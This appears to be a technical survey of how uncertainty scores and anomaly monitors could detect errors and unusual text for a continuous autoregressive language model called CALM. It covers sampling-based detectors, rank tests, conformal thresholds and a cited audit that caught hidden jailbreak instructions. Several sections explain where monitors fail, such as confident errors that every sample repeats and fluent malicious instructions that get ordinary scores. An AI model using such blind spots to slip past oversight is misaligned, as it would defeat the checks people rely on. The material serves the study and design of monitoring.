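### Kernel entropy on images, speech and answers

Gruber and Buettner tested their kernel entropy, which is the negative of the average similarity between two samples, on three kinds of generator. The first was a diffusion model that generates handwritten digits. They used a dataset that supplies endless variations on real digits, so they could measure how well each model matched the true distribution. They trained 20 models on separate sets of 60,000 images, generated 20 images of each digit with each model, and compared the images using a Gaussian kernel on their pixels.

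The kernel entropy of a single model had a correlation of about 0.95 with its kernel score, written as a loss, so the digits whose samples varied most also had the worst scores. But kernel entropy was much less closely related to the squared maximum mean discrepancy, the part of the loss caused by differences between the model and the true distribution. Disagreement between the 20 models was closely related to the discrepancy but only weakly related to the total loss.

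This result is weaker support for a monitor than one might expect from a correlation of 0.95. Handwriting varies more for some digits than for others, and a good model reproduces that variety, which raises both the spread of its samples and its unavoidable loss. One would therefore expect a high correlation even from a model that is nearly right everywhere. The correlation is also across ten digit classes, while a monitor has to judge individual outputs.

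Gruber and Buettner then cut the zeros to about 1% of each training set. After about five passes through the data, the models suffered mode collapse on zeros, meaning that they failed to reproduce the rare class. To see where the error came from, they split the expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = noise + bias + variance

The noise is the loss that even the true distribution would incur. The bias measures how far the models' average is from that distribution, and the variance measures how much the models differ from each other. Mode collapse raised only the bias. The variance kept falling because the models were failing in the same way.

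The variance in this experiment measures disagreement between models, so the result is direct evidence only about ensembles, not about the spread of samples from one model. That spread is unlikely to predict errors any better, though, because a model that replaces a rare case with a common one can do so in every sample. In text, the equivalent might be a model confusing an obscure person with a famous one when asked about the obscure one.

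For the speech experiment, Gruber and Buettner trained ten copies of Glow-TTS, a text-to-speech system, from different starting weights and generated ten waveforms for each of 100 test sentences. After training had converged, kernel entropy and the kernel loss were again strongly correlated, but negatively. Early in training the model's samples were too alike, and they spread out as it improved. The sentences it still handled badly were those whose samples remained too similar, so a monitor that flagged high spread would have flagged the sentences the model handled best.

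The image and speech experiments are the closest tests of spread measured directly on continuous outputs, and the relationship between spread and error had opposite signs in the two. The energy score rewards spread during training, which might prevent the narrowness seen in Glow-TTS, but a developer who wanted to use distances between CALM's latent vectors as a confidence signal would still have to check the sign on labelled examples.

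For language, Gruber and Buettner tested the 2022 OPT models on 7,983 questions from CoQA and 17,943 from TriviaQA. They counted an answer as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. They embedded the sampled answers, measured their similarity with a Gaussian kernel, and compared the resulting kernel entropy with five other signals, including P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, and entropy computed from token probabilities. Kernel entropy had the highest AUROC in almost all cases. A kernel on the raw text, with no embedding model, did worse but clearly beat a simple measure of word overlap.

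OPT is old, and its errors may not resemble those of current models. But it is in some ways closer to CALM than the models in newer studies are, because it has no instruction tuning and some versions are smaller than the largest CALM, which has 1.82 billion parameters. The result is encouraging for comparing CALM's finished answers by meaning, but it isn't evidence about latent distances, because the embeddings came from a separate model trained to represent meaning.

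### Grouping samples by meaning

The best-known detector based on sampling is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, describe how it works. The monitor draws several answers to the same question. A second model, trained to recognize when one statement follows from another, compares them in pairs, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The monitor then computes the entropy of the groups:

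semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

where p(C) is the probability of group C. The original version calculates p(C) from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A simpler version uses the share of samples that fall into the group, and this one would work with CALM.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question about someone's year of birth, all in different words. Nine mean 1912 and one means 1921. With exact matching, no two answers agree, so the collision rate is 0 and the entropy is log 10, or 2.3, the highest possible value for ten samples. If the answers are grouped by meaning, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, so the collision rate rises to 0.8 and the entropy falls to 0.33.

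*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with an opinion question. The model spread its token probabilities over many phrasings, but every answer took the same position.

Grouping by meaning also matters when a monitor reports its confidence as a number. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tests this on five models, including two versions of Gemini 2.5. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the rate of correct claims. This error was between 0.32 and 0.44 for a scorer based on exact matches, between 0.16 and 0.23 for semantic entropy, and between 0.10 and 0.15 for a scorer based on whether one text implies another. A raw collision rate of exact strings would therefore be a poor estimate of the probability that a claim is true.

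Sorting answers into groups discards small differences between them. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared grouping with a graded alternative on seven benchmarks. They scaled the matrix of similarities between all the samples so that its eigenvalues sum to one, then computed the entropy of those eigenvalues, known as the von Neumann entropy. This equals ordinary semantic entropy when every similarity is 0 or 1, and it also reflects partial disagreement when similarities lie in between.

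With GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on summaries of financial texts and 0.50 on reading handwritten cheques. The graded version reached 0.75 and 0.77. The samples evidently differed when the model was wrong, but too little to fall into separate groups. The advantage was less clear with the older GPT-4.1-mini, where the graded version scored only 0.47 and 0.58 on the same benchmarks. Each benchmark had at most 200 examples.

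### How much is lost without token probabilities?

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty estimators on Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Two of the four tasks ask for factual answers, one short and one long. The other two test whether an answer stays within a document supplied with the question and whether the model refuses to describe things that don't exist. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models.

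| Estimator | Needs token probabilities | Short answers | Long answers | Staying within a document | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Yes | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Yes | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, original version | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Average agreement between samples | No | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
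| Dispersion based on contradictions | No | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Word overlap between samples | No | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Length of the answer | No | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Claim-conditioned probability takes the most likely alternatives to each token and measures how much of their probability falls on ones that would contradict the claim. The average agreement between samples is close to Gruber and Buettner's kernel entropy, with similarities computed by a model that detects whether one sample implies another.

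On factual questions, the estimators that use only text did as well as those that use token probabilities, so CALM would lose little by not having these probabilities. On the other two tasks, the text-only estimators performed at or below chance, while the probability of the answer was still somewhat informative. A user could in principle reverse a signal that is reliably below 0.5, but only after learning that high agreement goes with errors on that task.

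The task with supplied documents shows one way this can happen. On this task, a statement counts as an error if the document doesn't support it, even if the statement is true. A model that often adds details from memory may add the same ones in every sample. For the larger Llama model, the share of answers with an unsupported statement also rose with length, from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, and token count predicted these errors better than any sampling method in the table.

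The ranking of the estimators changed so much between tasks that an estimator's success on one task was a poor predictor of its success on another. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings (1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated), was only 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks for the same model, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 between models on the same task. A developer who wanted to monitor CALM would therefore learn more from testing another model on the intended task than from testing CALM on a different task.

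These models are from 2023, and at least 86% of the short answers they attempted were wrong. Agnimo and colleagues chose them because human annotators had already labelled their answers to the document task. The results are less relevant to the best current models because the tested models are weak, but they may still be relevant to CALM, which is even smaller.

### Diffusion language models

Large diffusion language models are the most similar models to CALM that have been tested thoroughly. The common type starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over several steps, many at a time. It computes token probabilities at each step, but unlike in a model that writes from left to right, multiplying them does not give the probability of the finished text.

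Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, tested four diffusion language models on eight datasets covering question answering, mathematics, summarization and translation. They measured how well uncertainty scores identify poor outputs using the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which tracks the average quality of the remaining outputs as the most uncertain ones are discarded, up to half of the total. A PRR of 0 means that this works no better than discarding outputs at random, and 1 means that it works as well as discarding the worst outputs first.

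On the model LLaDA-1.5, methods that read token probabilities or attention weights from a single output averaged a PRR of 0.09 to 0.15, while methods that compare only the text of several samples averaged 0.34 to 0.36. Adding token probabilities designed for left-to-right models usually made sampling methods worse, and semantic entropy in its original form scored only 0.19. Detectors trained on labelled errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.37, so the best was barely better than comparing samples.

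This is the most encouraging result for CALM, because it shows that agreement between samples can still be useful without the usual likelihood. How useful it was depended on the task. Kernel language entropy, which applies the von Neumann entropy to a graph of which answers imply which others, had a PRR of 0.60 on TriviaQA, 0.22 on news summaries and 0.17 on school mathematics. All four models were instruction-tuned, unlike CALM.

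EigenScore did much better on the mathematics problems, with a PRR of 0.45. It measures how widely the samples are spread in the model's hidden states instead of in their text. CALM's Transformer also has hidden states, so a monitor could measure spread there too. But EigenScore was among the weaker methods in Agnimo and colleagues' tests, with an AUROC of 0.61 on short answers and 0.47 on long ones.

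Vazhentsev and colleagues also propose D-CoCoA, which uses the intermediate drafts that a diffusion model produces while generating an answer. One version multiplies the average negative log-probability of each token, measured when the model fixes it, by how much the drafts differ in meaning from the final text. It came close to the best sampling methods with roughly a hundredth of the extra computation.

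Comparing the drafts with the final text, which resembles a typicality score, worked better than comparing them with one another, which resembles a self-score. This suggests trying typicality on CALM as well, although drafts of one answer are not independent samples.

CALM can't use D-CoCoA because its one-pass head produces no drafts to compare. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where LLaDA-1.5 answers in a single step, the draft comparison had a PRR of −0.05. CALM with a diffusion head would have intermediate vectors, but nobody seems to have tested whether they carry a similar signal.

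The theoretical argument for D-CoCoA doesn't remove the main difficulty either. Vazhentsev and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the drafts and the final text is at most the model's training loss if the model has learned the true distribution. Otherwise, the bound needs an extra term for the discrepancy between the model's distribution and the true one, which a monitor can't observe.

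### Errors that every sample repeats

All these methods fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's top answer is wrong and 15 further samples all match it in meaning. They tested detectors on trivia and science questions with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied between samples, and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The second range follows almost directly from the definition, since no correct answer can have lower entropy than a wrong answer on which all the samples agree. How often self-consistent errors occur matters more, and estimates differ widely.

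*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. This criterion is strict, because a single difference in wording is enough to fail it. Pawar and colleagues instead counted the hallucinated answers whose samples were all grouped together as having the same meaning. The share ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Long summaries can meet this looser criterion even when they differ in an important figure, which would explain why the graded measure could still detect some of those errors.

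*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) finds that over 68% of a class of confident errors from instruction-tuned models persisted across ten new samples. Among answers to which the models gave an average probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.52 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The entropy of the final token distribution had higher AUROCs, 0.69 and 0.73, because the small probability left for other tokens carried some information. CALM has no token distribution from which to compute this entropy.

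How well the spread of samples predicts errors depends partly on why the model is wrong. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varies the prompt instead of drawing repeated samples from the same one. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, persisted when the prompt changed. Errors on the medical benchmark Med-HALT were more random, which suggests that the models were guessing. Sampling should be better at detecting guesses than misconceptions learned from training text.

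Rephrasing the question can expose some, but not all, of the errors that repeated sampling misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates confident errors that at least one equivalent phrasing corrects from those that no phrasing corrects. Existing detectors perform poorly on the second kind, for which signals from inside the model work better than comparing the meanings of answers.

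Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A larger CALM might therefore make fewer errors overall, but sample agreement would miss a greater share of them.

Two remedies in the same study don't depend on token probabilities. A small classifier trained on the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent errors when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Adding the hidden states of a second language model that had read the answer raised the range to 0.81–0.93. The second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that a 14-billion-parameter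 Qwen model consistently got wrong. Both classifiers need labelled examples, and both performed worse on questions from a different dataset.

### Ranking answers for abstention

A detector that misses some errors can still be useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested this on 12 models that answer questions about images. The models had 2 to 72 billion parameters and were right 61% of the time on average. Kernel language entropy, computed from ten samples, was the best single method, with an average AUROC of 0.74. If the models withheld their most uncertain answers to keep errors to at most 20% of the rest, they could still answer 46% of the questions. With a perfect ranking, they could answer about 76% within the same limit.

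The benefit depended on the form of the answer. At the same 20% limit, the models could answer 56% of questions that needed a full sentence but only 33% of those that needed a long response. For multiple-choice questions, samples often fell into only one or two groups, so semantic entropy gave little information. Seifi and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested is ready for safe deployment.

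The spread of samples can rank answers usefully and still miss a serious share of the errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and its samples all agree on 45 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Treating disagreement as a warning gives an AUROC of 0.75, about the level of the best sampling methods in these studies. If the model gives only the answers on which its samples agree, it answers 55 questions, and its error rate falls from 40% to 18%.

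Further tightening can't lower the error rate, because the 10 remaining errors have the same perfect agreement as the 45 correct answers. Drawing more samples would help only if the new samples disagreed on some of those errors. An error rate of 18% might be a worthwhile improvement for a search tool whose users check what they read. An application that could tolerate only 5% would need evidence from outside the samples, such as a trained classifier, a second model or a document to check the answer against.

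## Can these scores flag unusual inputs or abnormal outputs?

Besides wrong answers, a monitor might look for unusual text in the model's inputs, such as prompts, retrieved documents or messages from other systems, and for abnormal text in its outputs. A scoring rule needs an outcome to compare with the model's prediction. Text that the model didn't write provides one, so a monitor can compute its actual score. This test fails on the model's own output, which provides no such outcome.

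### Ranking a chunk of supplied text

A monitor would score a document by running CALM's Transformer over it once, which gives a hidden state before every chunk. It could then compute each chunk's energy score as in training, from the head's samples and the encoded chunk.

A poor score may only mean that the chunk was hard to predict. In *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022) deal with this problem in economic and financial forecasting by comparing the real outcome's score with the scores that the forecast's own samples would get. Within one context, the spread term of the energy score is the same for every outcome, so ranking outcomes by energy score is equivalent to ranking them by their mean distance to the samples.

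Applied to CALM, the test would go as follows.

1. Draw 99 vectors from the head at the current hidden state.
2. Encode the observed chunk, and draw one vector from the Gaussian distribution that the encoder returns.
3. For each of these 100 vectors, compute the mean distance to the other 99.
4. Count the samples whose mean distance is at least as large as the observed vector's, add 1 and divide by 100.

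The result is a p-value. If the observed vector follows the same distribution as the samples, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the p-value is 0.05 or less in 5% of cases. The smallest possible p-value is 0.01. *Joint probabilistic forecasting of wind speed and temperature using Bayesian model averaging* (2014) describes a tool that weather forecasters base on the same fact, the rank histogram, which shows whether the observed weather takes each rank among a set of forecasts equally often.

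Suppose the samples are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the observed value is 9. Its mean distance to the others is 7.5, and the next largest mean distance is 3.75, so the p-value is 1/5. An observed value of 9,000 would also give 1/5, because that is the smallest p-value possible with four samples.

The observed vector has to be a random draw from the encoder's Gaussian, not its centre. Shao and colleagues train the head on such draws, so its samples include the encoder's noise. When the model is certain of the next chunk, two samples lie about 4.8 apart, but the centre lies only about 3.4 from a typical sample, so it would rank as the most typical of the 100 vectors almost every time. A different chunk's centre would also look typical if it lay within about 3.4 of the right one. Alternatively, the monitor could re-encode the samples' decoded text, as described earlier, and use centres throughout.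 Identical chunks would then tie, and the monitor would have to order them at random to keep the ranks uniform.

The test can detect an unusual chunk only where the model is fairly sure what comes next. Under the earlier rough assumption that unrelated chunks lie about 16 apart, samples from an open-ended context are about 16 from each other, and almost any observed chunk is also about 16 from them, so an unusual one doesn't stand out. If the model instead gives one chunk a probability of 0.9 and scatters the rest, about ten of the 99 samples will be scattered chunks. An observed chunk that the model would never produce is no farther from the other samples than those ten are, so its p-value averages about 0.06.

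An abnormal chunk can be closer to the samples, on average, than they are to each other. If the samples form two equal clusters, each sample has a mean distance of about 10.4 to the others. A chunk whose vector falls halfway between the clusters is only about 9 from every sample, although its meaning may be unrelated to either cluster. Flagging unusually small distances as well as large ones would catch this case. It would still miss subtly wrong combinations of coordinates, because the energy score detects them poorly in high dimensions.

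### Adding up evidence over a document

A single chunk gives little evidence, so a monitor needs a way to combine evidence across chunks. If it raised an alarm at every chunk with a p-value of 0.01 or less, it would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in an ordinary 100-chunk document.

Statisticians call a score that accumulates in this way prequential, short for "predictive sequential". Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Prequential posteriors*, use one to fit forecasting models that can only be sampled. The prequential loss is

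L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

where ℓₜ scores the forecast for step t made from the real observations before it. An ordinary model's log-likelihood adds up over tokens in the same way, and a monitor could compute a similar total for CALM from the energy loss.

Neighbouring chunks are not independent, so the average score over a long document may not approach the expected score over all documents. Sinha Roy and colleagues give an example in which every observation in a sequence is the sum of one shared random offset, X₀, and fresh noise, both with mean 0 and variance 1. A forecaster who always predicts θ has an expected squared error of 2 + θ² over all possible sequences. Within one long sequence, however, the average error converges to (X₀ − θ)² + 1, which depends on that sequence's offset. Similarly, an ordinary poem or list of names may have a poor average score however long it is.

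Ranks allow for this, because they compare each chunk with the model's predictions at that point. If those predictions are right, each p-value is uniform whatever came before, so the p-values of successive chunks are independent. Ten chunks in a row with p-values of 0.3 or less would occur by chance about six times in a million, even though none of them would be suspicious alone.

To test a whole set of ranks, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the n ranks rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and sorted from smallest to largest, it is

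ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

The terms in the sum are zero if the ranks are evenly spaced, and they grow as the ranks bunch together anywhere.

A rejection may reflect a fault in the model's forecasts rather than unusual text, since Knüppel and colleagues designed their test to find such faults. A forecaster is overconfident if too many outcomes fall far from its samples, and underconfident if too many fall close to them. In their two-dimensional example, the real variance is twice the forecast variance. If we rank outcomes by predicted density, we can calculate that 32% of real outcomes fall in the forecast's outermost 10%, and 10% fall in its outermost 1%. A monitor with a 1% threshold would raise ten times as many false alarms as intended. No language model matches real text exactly, so the test will reject even ordinary text if the document is long enough.

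The scores are also conditional on the preceding text. A model may adapt to an odd document after a few chunks, and the rest will then get normal scores. Most of the evidence that the document is unusual may therefore be in its opening.

### The model's own output

If the monitor applies the rank test to a vector that the head has just produced, that vector and the 99 fresh samples all come from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. A threshold of 0.01 therefore flags 1% of outputs, whether the question is familiar or incomprehensible and whether the model is good or untrained. Using more samples or a different distance measure wouldn't help. Within one context, the test does flag the model's rarer outputs, but those may be correct, as the earlier example of a confident error showed.

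An alarm rate that differs from chance means the outputs didn't come from the sampler used for comparison. A hardware fault might have corrupted the vectors on their way to the decoder, or an operator might have replaced the model. Lowering the temperature would also change the alarm rate, because CALM's low-temperature method favours chunks that recur among its samples, so its outputs would look too typical next to ordinary samples.

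Zhu and colleagues tested whether ranks can reveal such changes in ordinary language models. They sent 100 user prompts to a service and ranked the single response to each among 100 responses from a trusted local copy of the model. In simulations, they varied the share of prompts that an altered model answered and averaged the test's detection rate over all shares. A test with no power would average about 0.05.

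| Alteration | Rank test | Kernel test on text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden jailbreak instructions | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank test uses the local model's token probabilities, so it would need a different score for CALM. The kernel test compares only the characters in two sets of responses, so it would work on CALM's text unchanged. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) formulates the problem as a test of whether two sets of samples share a distribution. The kernel test is only somewhat weaker than the rank test in these results, but it can react to trivial differences. It flagged one commercial service every time, until Zhu and colleagues found that the service was dropping a space at the start of each response.

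Both tests used 100 responses. An operator can use these tests to detect that the system has changed, but a user can't use them to identify an individual bad answer.

A second model can also score the output. Because that model didn't generate the text, the rank test works again and flags places where the two models' predictions differ enough. A flag doesn't show which model is wrong, though, and the test misses errors that both models make.

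### Do generated vectors suit the decoder?

Even an undamaged CALM might produce vectors unlike those its decoder was trained on. Du and Ma's experiment, mentioned earlier for its low agreement on generated vectors, gives some evidence about this.

Du and Ma fitted a linear map for each of the four positions in a chunk to predict which of 128,257 tokens the decoder would choose. They fitted the maps on vectors encoded from 4,096 web documents and tested them on 512 others. They then used CALM-M's head to generate one vector after each of 32,256 real passages and applied the same maps to these vectors. They also compared other properties of the encoded and generated vectors.

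| Measure | Vectors encoded from text | Vectors from CALM's head |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder's choices that the maps recover | 90.84% | 41.75% |
| The same, with better-fitted maps | 93.33% | 43.48% |
| Average length of the vectors | 10.64 | 10.56 |
| Average gap between the decoder's top two logits | 15.68 | 4.54 |
| Relative distance from the re-encoded chunk's centre | 0.393 | 0.816 |

Fitting the maps on generated vectors instead of encoded ones raised their agreement only from 43.2% to 43.9%, so a mismatch between the fitting and test data explains little of the drop. But the fits were still improving when training stopped, and Du and Ma don't conclude that 44% is the limit for a linear map.

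The last two rows are more relevant to monitoring. A logit gap of 15.68 means the decoder gives its top token millions of times the probability of the runner-up. At 4.54, the ratio is about 94. The decoder's top-token probabilities are evidently lower on generated vectors, even though its training on noisy vectors might have been expected to keep them near 1.

To compute the distance measure, one decodes a vector, encodes the resulting tokens again and calculates how far the original vector lies from the centre of that chunk's cloud. Generated vectors lie about twice as far from the centre as encoded ones. Nearly all draws from a cloud lie between 2.8 and 4 from its centre, so many generated vectors seem to lie outside the region that the encoder uses for the chunk they decode to.

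The decoder may still turn such vectors into good text, and CALM-M's BrierLM score is close to that of a small Transformer. Du and Ma present the differences as observations, not as an explanation of why the maps fail. They also generated only one chunk at a time after real text, so the results don't show whether the vectors drift further as the model continues from its own output.

They did not test whether chunks with a small logit gap or a large distance are worse than others. Both measures need only the small autoencoder and no extra samples, so the test would take little compute. Simpler checks might be enough to detect plain damage. Halving the encoded vectors cut the decoder's accuracy from 99.88% to 71.72%, while doubling them hardly changed it. A check on vector length would probably detect the halving.

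The distances are also a problem for the rank test on supplied text, which assumes that encoded and generated vectors are alike when the model is right. If each generated vector strays in its own direction, the encoded text will look too typical and the test will miss unusual chunks. If the generated vectors all stray in the same direction, ordinary text will look unusual. Decoding and re-encoding the samples before comparing them with the text should avoid both errors.

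### Unusual text with ordinary scores

Nobody seems to have tried the rank test on a continuous autoregressive language model. Detectors that measure distances in the hidden states of ordinary language models have been studied more, and the same approach could be used on the hidden states of CALM's Transformer.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could recognize when a model trained to summarize BBC news was given inputs from four other collections. The perplexity of the model's own summaries had an average AUROC of 0.64. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it reached only 0.42, so the model was usually more confident on these unfamiliar articles than on BBC ones. The paper mentions that such models often output "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. This may be part of the reason, since a model could produce that stock phrase with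 high confidence.

The Mahalanobis distance did better, with an average AUROC of 0.88, though only 0.69 on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. It measures how far an input's average embedding lies from the average for normal inputs, scaled by how much normal inputs vary in each direction. Hofmann and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to averaging token embeddings. If normal texts contain one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and unusual texts contain one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1), both averages are (0, 0). Their detector, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily, reached 0.99 overall and 0.97 on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Summing CALM's scores equally over all chunks could similarly hide a short abnormal passage.

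Distance can also rank inputs backwards. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) summarized how a small Qwen model's internal representations changed from layer to layer and measured each input's distance from normal examples. Hateful posts tended to score as more normal than the normal inputs did (AUROC 0.44). The AUROC was also below 0.5 on toxic comments from another source (0.47) and on ironic tweets (0.44). A classifier trained on labelled examples with the same features reached 0.64 on the hateful posts, so the features did contain useful information.

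An unusual group can be closer to the reference point on average than normal inputs are, because a group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre. If normal inputs are centred on the reference with a spread of 9, their average is 9. An unusual group whose centre is 1 away but whose spread is only 4 has an average of 5. The hateful posts were such a group, since their centre was farther out but they were more tightly clustered. Adjusting for spread raised the AUROC on hateful posts to 0.55 but lowered it on spam from 0.74 to 0.64. It also requires knowing which inputs are unusual, so it isn't a general remedy.

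The mean distance in the rank test could fail in the same way, because it also measures how far a vector is from the middle of a distribution. Fluent but unwelcome text, such as a malicious instruction in plain English, may well be easy to predict and get ordinary ranks throughout.

Saghir also found that text length can make a detector look better than it is. One published method had an AUROC of 0.92 on spam, but only 0.53 when the spam and normal messages were of similar length. With lengths matched, Saghir's own distance measure still reached about 0.85 on both spam and jailbreak prompts in the development data.

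### Thresholds from held-out text

A monitor can avoid relying on the model's calibration by comparing new text with real text. Conformal methods do this with a calibration set of ordinary documents that played no part in training the model or designing the score. The monitor computes one score per document, with higher meaning more unusual, and gives a new document the p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration documents with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

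where n is the size of the calibration set. *ConfHit* (2026) gives this formula, apart from the direction of the score, and the condition that it needs. The new document and the calibration documents must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. As *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) explains, an alarm at p-values below some level ε then has a false-alarm probability of at most ε.

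With 999 calibration documents and a 1% limit on false alarms, a monitor would flag a new document if fewer than ten of them scored at least as high. An overconfident model wouldn't change the false-alarm rate, because its overconfidence affects the calibration documents too. The calibration set has to be made up of whole documents, since chunks from the same document are related, and these should be similar in length to the deployed documents.

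The guarantee holds for any score, including a random number, so it does not indicate how many unusual documents the monitor will catch. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that p-values for different documents are not independent when they share a calibration set. An unlucky set raises the false-alarm rate for every later document. At a nominal rate of 1%, the true rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point when each set has 99 documents and 0.3 points when each has 999. Bates and colleagues also provide a stricter method whose p-values remain valid for the particular set in use.

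The effect of a shift in the data depends on what the threshold is for. If users of a news assistant start submitting computer code, an anomaly detector may flag most of it. These flags are correct in the sense that the code is unlike the calibration text, but they no longer separate harmful documents from harmless new ones.

If the threshold instead limits errors in the model's answers, a shift can break the guarantee without warning. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used labelled answers to calibrate a threshold meant to keep the error rate at or below 10% on the questions the model answered. When the prompt template changed to one that asked for reasoning, the error rate rose to 20.3%. Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled examples from the new template lowered it to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of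 the questions.

The distribution of scores can shift even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the temperature and numerical precision of eight small language models on four datasets. Changing these settings after calibration altered the distribution of scores, and tests that used the same settings for calibration and deployment substantially overstated reliability. Anyone running CALM would likewise need to recalibrate after changing the temperature, the autoencoder or the number of samples behind each score.

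## How many samples are needed, and from which distribution?

A monitor must estimate the spread of the model's distribution from samples. With too few samples, the estimate is mostly noise. If a setting or training step has narrowed the distribution, the estimate may be precise but still a poor measure of the model's underlying uncertainty.

### Counting matching pairs

With n samples, a monitor can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and report the share of them that match. If output v appears f_v times among the samples, this share is

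ĉ = Σᵥ f_v(f_v − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, a study of language models trained on their own output, traces this estimator to Edward Simpson's 1949 work on diversity. The estimator equals the collision rate c on average. Summing the squared observed frequencies would overestimate c by (1 − c)/n on average, because it counts every sample as matching itself. Dividing by N² in the energy loss makes the same error. Srivastava also notes that taking the logarithm of ĉ to estimate entropy reintroduces bias.

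The variance of the estimate is

[2 / (n(n − 1))] × [c − c² + 2(n − 2)(Σp³ − c²)]

The first part, c − c², is the variance of a single pair. The second part exists because pairs share samples. Σp³ is the chance that three samples are all identical. When it exceeds c², a sample that matches one other sample is more likely to match a third than an arbitrary sample is. The table gives the standard error, the square root of this variance, for four distributions.

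| Probabilities of the outputs | Collision rate | 2 samples | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.485 | 0.104 | 0.026 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.293 | 0.125 | 0.039 |
| 0.75 for one output, the rest never repeating | 0.5625 | 0.496 | 0.207 | 0.065 |
| 80 equally likely outputs | 0.0125 | 0.111 | 0.017 | 0.002 |

Two samples are nearly useless for a single context, as with the two-sample Brier estimate. With ten samples, a monitor can usually distinguish a nearly certain model from one that scatters its answers, but it can't rank two contexts of middling uncertainty. It would need about 75 samples in each context for the difference between collision rates of 0.38 and 0.50 to exceed two standard errors. The third row is the least favourable because the estimate depends heavily on how many of the samples are the dominant output.

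### When matches are rare

The last row of the table has the smallest standard errors, but with ten samples its standard error of 0.017 is larger than the collision rate. When matches are rare, the important quantity is the expected number of matches, c × n(n − 1)/2.

The Brier scores that Shao and colleagues report for their 12-layer test model give a rough idea of its collision rates. If the model were well calibrated on average, each score would equal the model's collision rate for runs of the corresponding length.

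| Tokens that must match | Collision rate | Matching pairs expected from 8 samples | From 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.218 | 6.1 | 1,080 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 1.9 | 341 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.7 | 128 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 0.35 | 62 |

Eight samples would produce an average of 0.35 matching pairs of four-token chunks, so at least 65% of contexts would show no match. Finding no match rules out very little. If a model gives one chunk a probability of 0.47 and spreads the rest thinly over many others, its collision rate is 0.22, but its eight samples would still all differ about one time in twenty.

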